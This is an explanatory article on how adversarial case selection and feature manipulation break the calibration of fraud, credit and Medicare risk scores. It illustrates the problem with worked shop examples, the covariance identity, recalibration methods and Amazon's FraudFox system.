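# Calibration claims for risk scores when adversaries choose which cases arrive

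## What a calibrated risk score claims

A risk score is a model's probability that a case will turn out badly, such as a card payment being fraudulent or a borrower defaulting. The score is calibrated when those probabilities match what later happens, so that about 2% of the cases scored 2% turn out badly. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 80% of the days forecast to have an 80% chance of rain. The weather does not react to the forecast, but fraudsters, borrowers and insurers can learn how a score affects them, and some of them can decide which cases reach the model. A calibration figure measured before they did so may describe a mix of cases that the model no longer receives.

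### Three uses of a risk score

Stripe, which processes payments for online shops, gives each card payment a score from 0 to 99. By default, according to *Transaction risk prevention*, 65 or above means elevated risk and 75 or above means high risk, and Stripe blocks the high-risk payments. *Risk setting and risk controls* describes the score as the probability that the payment leads to a fraudulent dispute or to an early fraud warning from the card issuer. Stripe is now replacing its default blocking rule, which relied on that one score, with separate models for separate outcomes. The choice of outcome matters because some card issuers settle fraud internally and never report it to the card network, so a score that gives the exact probability of a dispute will understate the probability of fraud.

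A lender uses the score to set an interest rate. Suppose money costs the lender 5% a year and a borrower who defaults repays nothing. To break even on one-year loans with default probability p, the lender must charge a rate r such that (1 − p)(1 + r) = 1.05. The break-even rate is 7.1% at p = 2% and 9.4% at p = 4%. If the loans scored 2% default at a rate of 4%, a lender charging 7.1% gets back about $1.03 for each dollar lent, less than the $1.05 that dollar cost.

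The largest sums are in health insurance. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover Americans who are entitled to Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimated that the government paid these plans $537 billion in 2025. The government pays a plan more for members with higher risk scores. *Accuracy of Medicare Advantage risk adjustment at the plan level* (Johnson, 2026) calculates the score of a 74-year-old woman. Her predicted annual spending is $10,727, made up of $4,170 for her age, sex and living situation, $1,753 for diabetes with chronic complications, and $4,804 for vascular disease with complications. Dividing by the average, $10,558, gives a score of 1.016.

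That score predicts a cost rather than a probability, so it is calibrated if, among people with a given predicted cost, the average actual cost equals the prediction. The incentive is also reversed, because a fraudster wants a low score, while an insurer wants members whose scores are high compared with what their care will cost.

### Checking calibration

The formal condition, in the survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), *Classifier Calibration*, is that for every score v,

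P(bad | score = v) = v.

A single case can't show whether a score is calibrated. If a payment scored 2% proves fraudulent, that is consistent with calibration, because one in fifty such payments should be fraudulent. Scores vary continuously, so few cases share exactly the same score. Analysts therefore group cases into score bands and compare the average score in each band with the share of cases that turned out bad. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce an early example, a table of 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40–49% band, or 53%, so those forecasts were somewhat low. In the 20–29% band, rain followed 7 of 31 forecasts, or 23%, which is about right. A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

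Checking whether low scores are calibrated takes a lot of data. In a band of 1,000 cases with a true rate of 2%, we would expect 20 bad cases, but chance alone will often produce anywhere from 11 to 29.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, makes the equivalent check with a predictive ratio, which is predicted spending divided by actual spending for a group. In its *Report to Congress* (2024), CMS sorted people into tenths by predicted cost. In every tenth, its 2024 model's predictions were between 2.8% below and 1.4% above actual spending, and CMS regards anything within 10% as reasonable. CMS is keeping that model for most plans' 2027 payments.

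All of these checks concern averages over people with similar scores. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, call calibration in this average sense "moderate". "Strong" calibration requires the predicted and actual rates to match in every possible subgroup, which is very hard even to verify, because dividing people into more and more subgroups leaves only a handful of cases in each.

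To reduce a reliability diagram to one number, analysts often use expected calibration error (ECE). They take the gap between average score and observed share in each band, ignore its sign, and average the gaps with each band weighted by its number of cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in band ÷ all cases) × |share bad in band − average score in band|.

Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example of 30 cases in five bands. In one band, seven cases have an average score of 0.77, but only 29% are positive, a gap of 0.48. The gaps in the other bands are smaller, and the weighted average gap is 0.187.

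*Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) used ten bands, but other choices can give quite different values of ECE for the same model. Weighting bands by their share of cases can also hide large errors in small bands. A band that holds one case in a thousand can be wrong by 50 percentage points and add only 0.0005 to the total. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) raises a similar complaint about single predictions that are wildly wrong. Some analysts instead report the largest gap in any band, which catches the error in the small band but is unstable when a band holds very few cases.

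The Brier score, which needs no bands, is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a bad case and 0 for a good one. Lower is better. The Brier score equals the sum of calibration loss and refinement loss. Calibration loss is the average squared gap between each score and the true share of bad cases among cases with that score. Refinement loss is the penalty for giving good and bad cases the same score.

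A hypothetical shop shows why the split between calibration loss and refinement loss matters. The shop takes 100,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. One model scores every payment 1%. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but useless for deciding what to block. Its Brier score is 0.0099, all of it refinement loss. Another model scores every honest payment 2% and every fraudulent payment 3%. Blocking the payments scored 3% would stop all the fraud and no honest payments, but the model is badly calibrated because every payment it scores 3% is fraudulent. Its Brier score is 0.0098, all of it calibration loss. The models have nearly the same Brier score despite having opposite faults. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, a 2024 guidance paper, advises reporting calibration and ranking ability separately because overall measures mix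 the two.

### Ranking, and errors at a threshold

The usual measure of ranking ability is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly picked bad case scores higher than a randomly picked good case, with ties counting as half. The model that scores everything 1% has an AUC of 0.5, no better than a coin toss. The model that uses 2% and 3% has a perfect AUC of 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so if a lender halves every score from a calibrated model, the AUC stays the same, but the scores are no longer calibrated and can lead the lender to misprice every loan.

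Medicare once paid private plans using a formula that predicted average spending well but ranked individuals poorly. The formula relied mainly on demographic facts such as age and sex. CMS notes that the formula's predictive ratios could be equal or close to 1.0 for groups defined by age and sex, even though it explained very little of the variation in spending between individuals.

Many users of a score block every case that scores above a threshold and let the rest through. Feng and colleagues point out that calibration is useful here. If the scores are true probabilities, the best threshold follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. It is the cost of stopping a good case divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of passing a bad one. A shop that loses three times as much from a fraud as from turning away an honest customer should set its threshold at 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%.

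Calibration does not determine how many mistakes the shop will make, and those mistakes can be counted in two different ways. The band error rate is the share of cases in a low-score band that are bad. The miss rate is the share of all bad cases that score below the threshold. The table gives both rates for two shops that block at 25%. Shop A is the shop above, now with a more useful model, and Shop B is much smaller and attracts a great deal of fraud.

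| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| All payments | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraudulent payments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Payments scored below 25% | 99,000 | 500 |
| Fraudulent payments scored below 25% | 600 | 100 |
| Band error rate | 600 ÷ 99,000 = 0.6% | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% |
| Miss rate | 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60% | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% |

Shop A could truthfully advertise that more than 99% of the payments it lets through are honest. It also lets through most of the fraud. Shop B catches nine frauds in ten, and one in five of the payments it accepts is still fraudulent. The scores could be perfectly calibrated in both shops. One identity connects the two rates:

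band error rate = miss rate × (share of all cases that are bad) ÷ (share of all cases in the band).

When bad cases are rare, a model can easily have a low band error rate and still miss nearly all of them. An operator needs the band error rate to decide whether to trust a single accepted payment, and the miss rate to work out how much of the fraud the model stops. Stripe tracks recall, which is one minus the miss rate, and the false positive rate, which is the share of good cases that the model wrongly flags.

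### The stream of cases behind the numbers

Suppose an advertising campaign brings Shop A 99,000 more honest payments, all with low scores. Its band error rate halves to 0.3%, even though the model is the same, the same 600 frauds get through, and the miss rate is still 60%.

Each of the measures above describes a model together with a joint distribution D of cases and outcomes, meaning how often each kind of case arrives and how often each kind turns out bad. The calibration condition is therefore P_D(bad | score = v) = v, and the ECE, Brier score, AUC, band error rate and miss rate need the same subscript. People tend to drop it and speak of "a calibrated model", as if calibration were a property of the software. Silva Filho and colleagues limit their survey to models that run in the setting where they were calibrated, allowing only for changes in how common bad cases are or in how serious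 each kind of mistake is.

Medicare does not meet that condition even before anyone reacts to the score. Johnson explains that CMS estimates the model on people in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly, and then uses it to pay private plans. Members of those plans may differ from people in traditional Medicare, and their doctors may record illnesses differently.

The natural distribution is the stream of cases that arrives when nobody is reacting to the score. It still includes thieves who use stolen cards without considering the shop's fraud model, and borrowers who were always going to default. For a score that has been in use for years, the natural distribution may be hard to observe because the historical data already include people's reactions.

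A stream of cases can diverge in three ways from the one used to measure the score, and what an evaluator can promise depends on how it diverges.

Drift is change that nobody intends as a response to the score. For example, defaults rise in a recession, shopping habits shift in December, or an expensive new drug makes one diagnosis costlier to treat. A large theft of card numbers is also drift if the thieves would have used the numbers in the same way whatever the model did. Drift can seriously damage calibration, but nobody steers it toward the cases where the model is most wrong.

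Case selection means choosing which existing cases to send, without altering them. A fraudster with a thousand stolen cards tries small purchases and keeps the cards that go through. A loan broker learns which applicants a lender underprices and sends those. An insurer designs benefits that appeal to people who are healthier than others with the same diagnoses. Calibration may fail even when every record is accurate, because a score band usually mixes safer and riskier cases and the sender may be able to tell them apart.

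Feature manipulation means altering what the model sees of a case to change the case's score. A fraudster might route a purchase through a computer near the cardholder's home, or a borrower might move debt to an account the lender does not check. Johnson gives an invented example of two health plans whose members are equally ill. One plan raises its average score from 1.035 to 1.085 just by recording diagnoses more intensively. Its rebate, the extra money a plan receives when it bids below the government's benchmark, rises from $88 to $120.

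Honest change and manipulation can be hard to tell apart. A borrower who pays off a credit card just before applying for a loan raises the chance of a good score, and may also have become a slightly safer borrower. Selection and manipulation can also occur together, as when an insurer attracts healthier members and then records more diagnoses for them. Either is called a "response" when someone does it because of the score.

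## How choosing the cases breaks a calibrated score

The effect of case selection on the error rate at a given score depends on how closely the sender's choices follow risk that the score misses. Disguising bad cases as safe ones can do more damage, because it breaks the calibration of even a score that uses everything known about a case.

### Two kinds of payment with one score

Suppose an online shop takes 100,000 payments. Its model scores 90,000 of them at 0.1% and the other 10,000 at 9%. In the first group 90 payments turn out to be fraudulent, and in the second 900 do, so the score is perfectly calibrated. A manual check costs the shop $1 and prevents a $200 loss if the payment is fraudulent, so the shop checks payments with scores above 0.5% and accepts the rest.

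The model's score does not depend on what the customer is buying. Of the 90,000 low-scored payments, 1,000 are for gift cards, and 45 of those are fraudulent. The other 89,000 are for ordinary goods, and 45 of those are also fraudulent. The true risk is therefore 4.5% for gift cards and about 0.05% for ordinary goods, but all 90,000 payments have a score of 0.1%.

Now suppose a website starts referring customers to the shop. The site earns a commission on each accepted order, bears none of the fraud losses, and finds gift-card buyers the easiest to attract. Every order it sends has a score of 0.1% but a true risk of 4.5%. At that risk, a $1 check would save the shop $9 on average, but the shop accepts the orders unchecked. If gift-card orders become ten times as common, the low band will hold 99,000 payments, including 495 frauds, and its fraud rate will have risen from 0.1% to 0.5%.

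*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) examines this hidden spread of risk, called grouping loss. In its example, a calibrated model gives a set of patients a 60% chance of cancer. Some could belong to a subgroup in which everyone has cancer, and others to a subgroup in which only 20% do. For the Brier score, grouping loss is the variance of true risk among cases with the same score. In the shop's low band, it makes up only about 2% of the Brier score, so it is hard to notice from that score alone. Nobody can observe the true risk of a single payment, but the shop can put a lower limit on grouping loss by dividing payments with the same score into groups and comparing their fraud rates.

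### The covariance identity

Let x stand for everything the model or the sender can observe about a case, and let η(x) be the true risk of cases with those details under the natural distribution. The sender's choices multiply the natural frequency of such cases by a weight w(x). A weight of 1 leaves the frequency unchanged, and a weight of 0 means those cases stop arriving.

If the score is calibrated on the natural distribution, the average true risk among cases with score v is v:

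E[η | score = v] = v.

In the new stream each case counts w(x) times, so the new rate is a weighted average:

new rate at v = E[wη | score = v] ÷ E[w | score = v].

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The numerator is therefore v × E[w | score = v] + Cov(w, η | score = v), and dividing gives

**new rate at v = v + Cov(w, η | score = v) ÷ E[w | score = v].**

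The covariance is positive if the sender favors the riskier cases at that score and negative if the sender favors the safer ones. For orders through the referral site, w is 1 for gift cards and 0 for everything else. In the low band, the average weight is 1/90 and the covariance is about 0.00049. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives 4.4 percentage points, and adding the original 0.1% gives 4.5%.

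Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, prove the identity for a filter that keeps or drops each case. They show that a calibrated score stays calibrated on the kept cases if and only if the covariance is zero at every score. In their example, a model gives 1,000 items a score of 0.10, and 100 of them are positive. A filter with extra information keeps 200 items, 40 of them positive, so the positive rate among the kept items is 0.20.

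If a sender chooses cases by score alone, w is the same for all cases with a given score, so the covariance stays at zero. The score remains calibrated, but the miss rate can still change. If the shop's low-scored business doubles with the same mix of customers, the low band will hold 180,000 payments, 180 of them fraudulent. Both scores are still exactly right, but the miss rate rises from 9% (90 of 990 frauds) to 17% (180 of 1,080).

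The band error rate can also move when a band covers a range of scores. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) splits the error rate below a threshold into the average score and the average calibration error there. A calibrated score has zero calibration error, so the error rate cannot exceed the threshold. A sender who knows only the score could raise the band error rate by crowding cases just under the shop's 0.5% threshold, but could not push it above 0.5%. If the sender knows more than the score, the rate can exceed 0.5% by an amount that depends partly on the selection limit, the smallest share of the band that the sender can single out.

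### When the sender knows no more than the model

Suppose the shop adds the basket's contents to its model, and each payment's score now equals η(x). All cases with the same score then have the same true risk, so choosing among them cannot produce a covariance. The referral site can still send thousands of gift-card orders, but these now score 4.5%, so the shop will check them.

This protection depends on x covering everything the sender knows. A score that is right for every kind of basket may be wrong for some group that only the sender can recognize. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) points out that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every possible group. One such group is the set of cases that will turn out bad, and a thief paying with stolen cards knows which payments belong to it.

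Somani and colleagues tested how much the sender's extra information matters, using 16.5 million ad impressions from the advertising company Criteo. They calibrated a score for the chance of a click, then kept 10% of the impressions, favoring those that a second model rated most likely, or least likely, to lead to a purchase. When both models had the same information, selection moved the average gap between clicks and scores by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, because a fitted score only approximates η. When the second model also had information withheld from the click score, such as the history and cost of the ads, the gap moved by about 7 points. In a similar test on video recommendations, no shift exceeded 0.9 points even with the extra information. Hidden information harms calibration only to the extent that it predicts the outcome among cases with the same score.

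Covariate shift is the statistical term for a change in how often each x arrives while η(x) stays fixed. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states that multiplying each old case's loss by w(x) and averaging gives the average loss in the new stream. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves that weighting can restore calibration when the weights are known or well estimated, and calls the problem "hopeless" when they are unknown and can take any form. The shop can estimate the weight on gift cards by counting gift-card orders before and after the referral site appeared, but it cannot estimate a weight for a detail it never recorded.

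The people being scored can do the selecting themselves. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models job candidates who decide whether to apply to a firm that screens applicants with a classifier. Candidates who apply have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. For each group, the firm publishes the share of people passing the screen who prove to be qualified, and candidates apply only if that share is high enough to justify taking the test that follows. In the paper's constructed examples, changing how common qualified people are in one group makes accuracy among applicants higher than, lower than or equal to accuracy in the whole population. An evaluator who knows only that people select themselves therefore cannot tell whether the measured accuracy is too high or too low.

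### Creating bad cases where scores are low

In a variant of the original example of 100,000 payments, every kind of payment in the low band, including gift cards, has a true risk of 0.1%, and every kind in the high band has a true risk of 9%. The score equals η, so choosing among these kinds of payment cannot break its calibration.

Thieves then discover that an order scores 9% if it goes to an address other than the cardholder's. They start sending goods to the cardholder's address and intercepting the parcels. As a result, 720 of the 900 frauds in the high band move to the low band, while honest customers order as before.

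| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Payments scored 0.1% | 90,000 | 90,720 |
| Frauds among them | 90 | 810 |
| Fraud rate at a score of 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.89% |
| Payments scored 9% | 10,000 | 9,280 |
| Frauds among them | 900 | 180 |
| Fraud rate at a score of 9% | 9% | 1.9% |
| Miss rate | 9% | 82% |
| Total frauds predicted | 990 | 926 |
| Total frauds observed | 990 | 990 |

The shop used to accept one fraud in eleven and now accepts more than four in five, yet a check of the overall average nearly passes. The scores predict 926 frauds, 6% fewer than occurred, which would fall within the 10% tolerance that CMS applies to Medicare's predictions. The low band has 719 more frauds than predicted and the high band has 655 fewer, so most of the error cancels. Somani and colleagues warn against relying on totals for this reason. The ECE ignores the signs of the errors, so they can't cancel, but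 it is still only 1.4 percentage points because fraud is rare and the gap in the large low band is less than one point. The damage is visible in the AUC, which falls from 0.91 to 0.54, close to random guessing. A shop that looked for fraud only among the payments it checks would see it drop by four-fifths there, and might conclude that the thieves had left.

Here the thieves have changed η itself. One in every 1,000 payments with the details of a low-risk order used to be fraudulent. Now eight more frauds arrive with the same details, which raises the fraud rate to nine in 1,008, or 0.89%. Reweighting the old data cannot reproduce that rate, because no kind of low-scored payment in the old data had a risk above 0.1%.

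*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes the same mechanism in school admissions. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, so a school might use it to select pupils. Parents could then fill an attic with unread books. This would not change the child's prospects, so a large number of books would no longer predict the same level of success.

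η can change without anyone falsifying anything. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes applicants to American colleges who take both main admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT, and report only the better result. The college cannot tell them from applicants who took one test. Applicants with a single high score used to be people who took one test and did well, but now they also include people who did badly on the other test.

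The thieves in the shop example could also switch to stolen cards whose payments happen to score 0.1%, without altering any payment. This is still case selection, but they select on a fact missing from the model's data, that the card is stolen. The table would look the same. For the shop, extra frauds would arrive among payments with identical recorded details, so η would rise for those details.

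An equation from evolutionary biology keeps the effects of selection and creation apart. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, explains how the equation splits any change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to changes in the trait itself. George Price, who devised it around 1970, meant it to cover selection in general as well as selection among genes. With true risk as the trait and Δη as the change in risk for cases of a given kind, it becomes

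new rate at v − v = Cov(w, η | score = v) ÷ E[w | score = v] + E[w × Δη | score = v] ÷ E[w | score = v].

The covariance accounts for the whole error in the referral site case, where Δη is zero. When the thieves change the delivery address, the covariance is zero and all 0.79 points come from the second term.

The two terms also have different limits. A sender who only selects among existing kinds of payment cannot push the fraud rate above that of the riskiest kind, which was 4.5% in the gift-card example. Thieves who can imitate a low-risk order are not bound by that limit, and with enough stolen cards they could make half of the low band fraudulent.

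### Choosing cases that the score overrates

Some people profit when a score is too high. Suppose a company offers to cover the shop's fraud losses for a fee equal to the predicted loss. At $200 a fraud, a payment scored 9% costs $18 to insure. Half of the original 10,000 high-scored payments come from established customers who have recently moved house, and only 100 of these 5,000 are fraudulent. The other 5,000 include 800 frauds. The company has its own records of who has moved, so it covers only the safer half. It collects $90,000 and pays out $20,000.

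The covariance in the identity is now negative. The company's payments have a score of 9% and a true rate of 2%. Its choice leaves the shop with 5,000 payments that also score 9% but have a true rate of 16%. An insurer paid according to Medicare's risk scores has the same motive as this company.

Errors in this direction can arise without anyone trying to exploit the score. Somani and colleagues measured them in Microsoft's search advertising system, where a model estimates the probability that an ad is relevant to a search, and filters then remove some ads before an auction. In two regions, the ECE was 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points when the model produced the scores, but about 8 points among the ads that passed the filters, even though the model had not changed. Near the top of the score range, the share of ads that were relevant was 6 to 24 points below the scores. Almost all of the average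 error came from the filters keeping less relevant ads among those with similar scores. This is good evidence that ordinary selection can make a well-calibrated score miscalibrated in practice, but it doesn't show that an adversary could find the same cases.

### The same problem in insurance markets

Economists call the positive-covariance case adverse selection. Einav and Finkelstein (2011), in *Selection in Insurance Markets*, describe an insurer that must offer one price to people whose differences in risk it cannot see. In one of their examples, a quarter of the men have an expected cost to the insurer of 20 each, and the rest 4 each. The average is 8, so the insurer would break even at that price if every man bought the insurance. But the low-cost men will pay at most 7.5, so only the high-cost men buy. A price that matches the average cost of the whole group is therefore far too low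 for the buyers.

An insurer that resets its price each year to the previous year's average cost can drive out more customers each time, until none are left. Economists call this a death spiral, and Einav and Finkelstein cite a study of one in a health plan for Harvard employees.

Economists test for adverse selection by comparing people who were offered the same price and checking whether those who bought more cover cost the insurer more. The equivalent for a risk score is to compare cases with the same score, since riskier cases are supposed to have higher scores. A positive result in the insurance test could mean that costly people chose more cover, or that people with more cover took less care, which economists call moral hazard. Moral hazard corresponds to the Δη term, because the same person becomes more expensive. Similarly, the shop cannot tell from a fraud rate of 0.89% in the low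 band whether the senders selected existing kinds of payment or created new ones.

Selection can also favor the insurer. Einav and Finkelstein report that cautious people are more likely to buy long-term care insurance and less likely to enter a nursing home. So even in markets where buyers know more than sellers, the sign of the covariance has to be measured.

Selection can depend on information that the scorer already has but does not use. *Testing for Adverse Selection with "Unused Observables"* (Finkelstein and Poterba, 2006) studied 52,824 British annuities, which pay the buyer an income for life and so cost the insurer more when the buyer lives longer. In the 1990s the insurer set its prices by age and sex, and knew each buyer's postcode but did not use it. Among 65-year-old men, the estimated chance of dying within five years was 10.7% in a district with average education levels and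 9.7% in a clearly better-educated one. People in better-educated districts also bought larger annuities, by well under 1%. They may have had more money to invest and no intention of exploiting the price, but their purchases still raised the insurer's costs. British insurers have since begun to use postcodes in their prices.

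## View one: measure on real traffic and keep recalibrating

Fraud teams and bank model validators (staff who check a bank's models independently of the people who built them) can accept everything in the shop examples and still see no need to plan for hypothetical attackers. A shop's live payments already include thieves who have studied its model. When the thieves change tactics, customers dispute the payments, and the team learns where its scores have gone wrong and can correct them using real attacks. Precautions against hypothetical attacks cost money every month, even if no one attempts one.

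Suppose the shop's 100,000 payments arrive in a month. In a normal month, the shop spends $10,000 checking the payments scored 9% and loses $18,000 to the 90 frauds it accepts, a total of $28,000. After thieves learn to use the cardholder's address and intercept the parcels, it spends $9,280 on checks and loses $162,000 to fraud, a total of $171,280. Checking every payment would cost $100,000 a month. Doing that every month is cheaper than always keeping to the usual checks only if thieves attack on this scale in more than half of all months. If the team notices attacks quickly, checking everything only during an attack can cost less than either policy.

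### Recalibrating the score

To recalibrate, the team keeps the model and changes how its output translates into a probability. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, to recent cases with known outcomes:

log-odds of new score = a × (log-odds of old score) + b,

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). With a = 1 and b = 0, the scores stay as they were. A higher b raises every score, and an a between 0 and 1 pulls the scores closer together.

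Sometimes only the base rate changes, meaning the share of all cases that are bad. If it goes from π to π′, the team can multiply the odds of each score, p ÷ (1 − p), by

[π′ ÷ (1 − π′)] ÷ [π ÷ (1 − π)].

If fraud at the shop doubles from 0.99% to 1.98% of payments, this factor is about 2.02. A score of 0.1% becomes 0.2%, and a score of 9% becomes 16.7%. The correction works if the new frauds resemble the old ones, as they might after a large theft of card numbers.

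It does not correct for the thieves who intercept parcels. They leave fraud at 0.99% of all payments, so the factor is 1 and every score stays the same. Platt scaling, fitted to the payments made after the change, gives a = 0.17 and b = −3.53, which turns scores of 0.1% and 9% into the correct rates of 0.89% and 1.9%. Both are above the shop's 0.5% threshold, so the shop now checks every payment, and its monthly cost falls from $171,280 to $100,000.

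Recalibration with a positive a never changes the order of the scores, so the AUC is still 0.54 and the cost does not return to $28,000. The shop needs new information to tell the thieves' orders from honest ones again, such as whether someone has asked the courier to redirect the parcel.

Recalibration doesn't solve the referral site problem either. Once gift-card orders are ten times as common, the shop would raise every score in the low band to 0.5%, which is still far too low for gift cards and now too high for ordinary goods. The shop has to rebuild the model to separate gift-card orders from the rest.

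### Drift alarms and outcome monitoring

A team can look for trouble before it knows any outcomes, by comparing recent cases with older ones. Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI). They sort cases into groups and calculate

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share).

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little has changed and a value above 0.25 means a lot has. The referral site raises the share of gift cards among low-scored payments from 1.1% to 10.1%, which brings the index for basket contents to 0.21. That should prompt someone to investigate. But the index for the scores is below 0.001, because the low and high bands keep almost the same shares of payments. The parcel thieves hardly change the score index either. This kind of alarm works only if the team monitors a detail that the response changes.

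In outcome monitoring, the team repeats the band-by-band calibration check every month. The shop expects 90 frauds a month in the low band, and chance alone would rarely take the count outside 71 to 109. The parcel thieves raise it to 810, which the team would easily notice once all the outcomes were in.

### Guidance for US banks

US bank supervisors have recommended this kind of monitoring and correction for years. Their main document was SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. Banks were to review each model at least once a year and back-test it by comparing its forecasts with outcomes from a period the developers had not used. If outcomes consistently fell outside limits the bank had set in advance, the bank was to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model.

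The full text, published by the OCC (2011), adds safeguards. Independent reviewers should examine each recalibration, and the bank should test the old and adjusted models side by side against actual outcomes. It should also track cases where staff override the model, because overrides that consistently improve the results suggest the model needs revision. Reviewers should not rely on complaints from the model's users, who are less likely to question an error that benefits them.

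The same text gives some reasons to be skeptical of worst-case figures. It supports caution in general, but warns that an extreme point on a modeled distribution may not be conservative if the distribution is wrong. Too much conservatism can also lead staff to discount the model's output, or discourage the bank from improving the model. These are good reasons to ask where a worst-case figure came from, but they do not show that the average on last year's traffic is safer to use.

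On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance keeps outcomes analysis, ongoing monitoring and recalibration, but leaves their timing to each bank. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

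Both versions list changes in products, exposures, activities, clients and market conditions for banks to watch. Neither list includes people who change their behavior because of the model. A bank could count such people under "clients", but it could follow the guidance closely and still treat every deterioration as drift.

The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC (2026) has a separate framework for examiners that covers banks' use of these systems, including for fraud detection. It suggests stronger controls where a system's failure or misuse would do more harm.

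### FraudFox at Amazon

*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that automates much of this work at Amazon. Several models score the risk of each order. FraudFox multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability of fraud, y. It then either passes the order or sends it to a human investigator.

When the system learns whether an order was fraudulent (z = 1) or honest (z = 0), it updates the weights:

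new weights = old weights + a × K × (z − y).

z − y is the forecast error. K determines how far each weight moves, and is larger when the system is less certain of its weights. It comes from the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy observations. If FraudFox passes an order that turns out to be fraudulent, the models that gave the order high scores gain influence.

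The multiplier a (unrelated to the a in Platt scaling) controls how much the filter discounts older data. At a = 1 the filter works in the usual way and its uncertainty falls with each outcome, but above 2 its uncertainty rises with each outcome, so the weights follow recent orders more closely.

Butler and colleagues also expect fraudsters to probe the system and then keep their orders just below the threshold for investigation. They therefore give each order an importance weight of βe^(−αD), where D is the order's distance from that threshold and α and β are adjustable settings. Orders close to the threshold count most, so if many fraudulent orders collect there, the system learns from them faster.

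The line itself comes from a comparison of expected profits. Let v be the order's price, m the profit margin, d the share of the price lost to a fraud, c the cost of an investigation, and f the cost of annoying an honest customer. FraudFox passes the order if its probability of fraud is below

(c + f + vm) ÷ (vd + vm + f).

With a margin of 10%, a loss of 90%, and invented costs of $5 for an investigation and $20 for annoying a customer, the limit is 43% for a $50 order, 14% for a $500 order and 10.5% for a $5,000 order. It never falls below 10%, however high the price. Butler and colleagues reject the simpler rule of investigating every order whose price multiplied by its probability exceeds a fixed amount, because it would send almost every expensive order to an investigator, including those from honest customers.

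The number of investigators limits how many orders Amazon can examine. FraudFox prepares for changes in that number by training many versions of itself, with different values of α and β and different proportions of fraudulent and honest examples. For each version it records the number of investigations and the fraud caught per investigation, in dollars. It discards any version that another beats on both measures. If the team loses investigators, a manager can pick a remaining version that needs fewer investigations.

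The main result is a graph, smoothed with a moving average, in which losses from missed fraud are visibly lower with FraudFox than without it. Butler and colleagues do not give the savings in dollars. They also ran a test on artificial data with two risk models, one nearly perfect and the other nearly useless, which swapped quality partway through. Errors jumped at the swap. They stayed high with fixed weights but fell again under FraudFox, and fell faster with forgetting switched on.

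The graph is evidence that continual adjustment saves money on real traffic. The artificial test is weaker evidence about adversaries, because the change happened once and nobody reacted to the system's recovery. Neither result shows whether the combined score is calibrated, although the rule for passing orders treats it as a true probability. Training on a different proportion of fraudulent examples shifts that probability, so the system would need something like the base-rate correction before its cost calculation could be right.

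### Waiting for outcomes

FraudFox can learn from an order only after someone finds out whether it was fraudulent. Butler and colleagues note that some fraud patterns subside before the labeled orders arrive. For card payments, the evidence often comes as a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank disputes and reverses the payment. Visa and Mastercard generally allow 120 days for fraud disputes.

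Suppose reports of fraud at the shop arrive evenly over those 120 days. At the end of the month in which the parcel thieves start, the month's payments are 15 days old on average, so an eighth of the frauds have been reported. The shop knows of about 101 of the 810 frauds in the low band. It divides 101 by the band's 90,720 payments and gets a fraud rate of 0.11%. The model scored those payments at 0.1%, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated even though the attack has multiplied the band's fraud rate by nine.

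The team can avoid this mistake by comparing payments of the same age. By the end of a normal month, it would know of about 11 frauds in the low band, so 101 known frauds is alarming. The team could multiply that count by eight to estimate the final total, and recalibrate at once. Early fraud warnings from card issuers can also shorten the label delay.

The answer assumes that victims report the new frauds as promptly as they reported the old ones. Thieves could make that assumption less accurate by choosing cards whose owners seldom read their statements. A more cautious team might wait for complete outcomes, but the last deadline for disputing the first month's payments falls five months after the attack began. Waiting that long would cost the shop about $356,000 more than checking every payment from the start. If thieves change tactics every two months, a score fitted only to complete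 outcomes will always be based on tactics they have abandoned.

Giving old data less weight makes this problem harder. The newest payments are the most relevant to the current attack, but they also have the fewest confirmed frauds. A system that counts every undisputed payment as honest and gives the newest payments the most weight will learn to score the latest tactic as safe.

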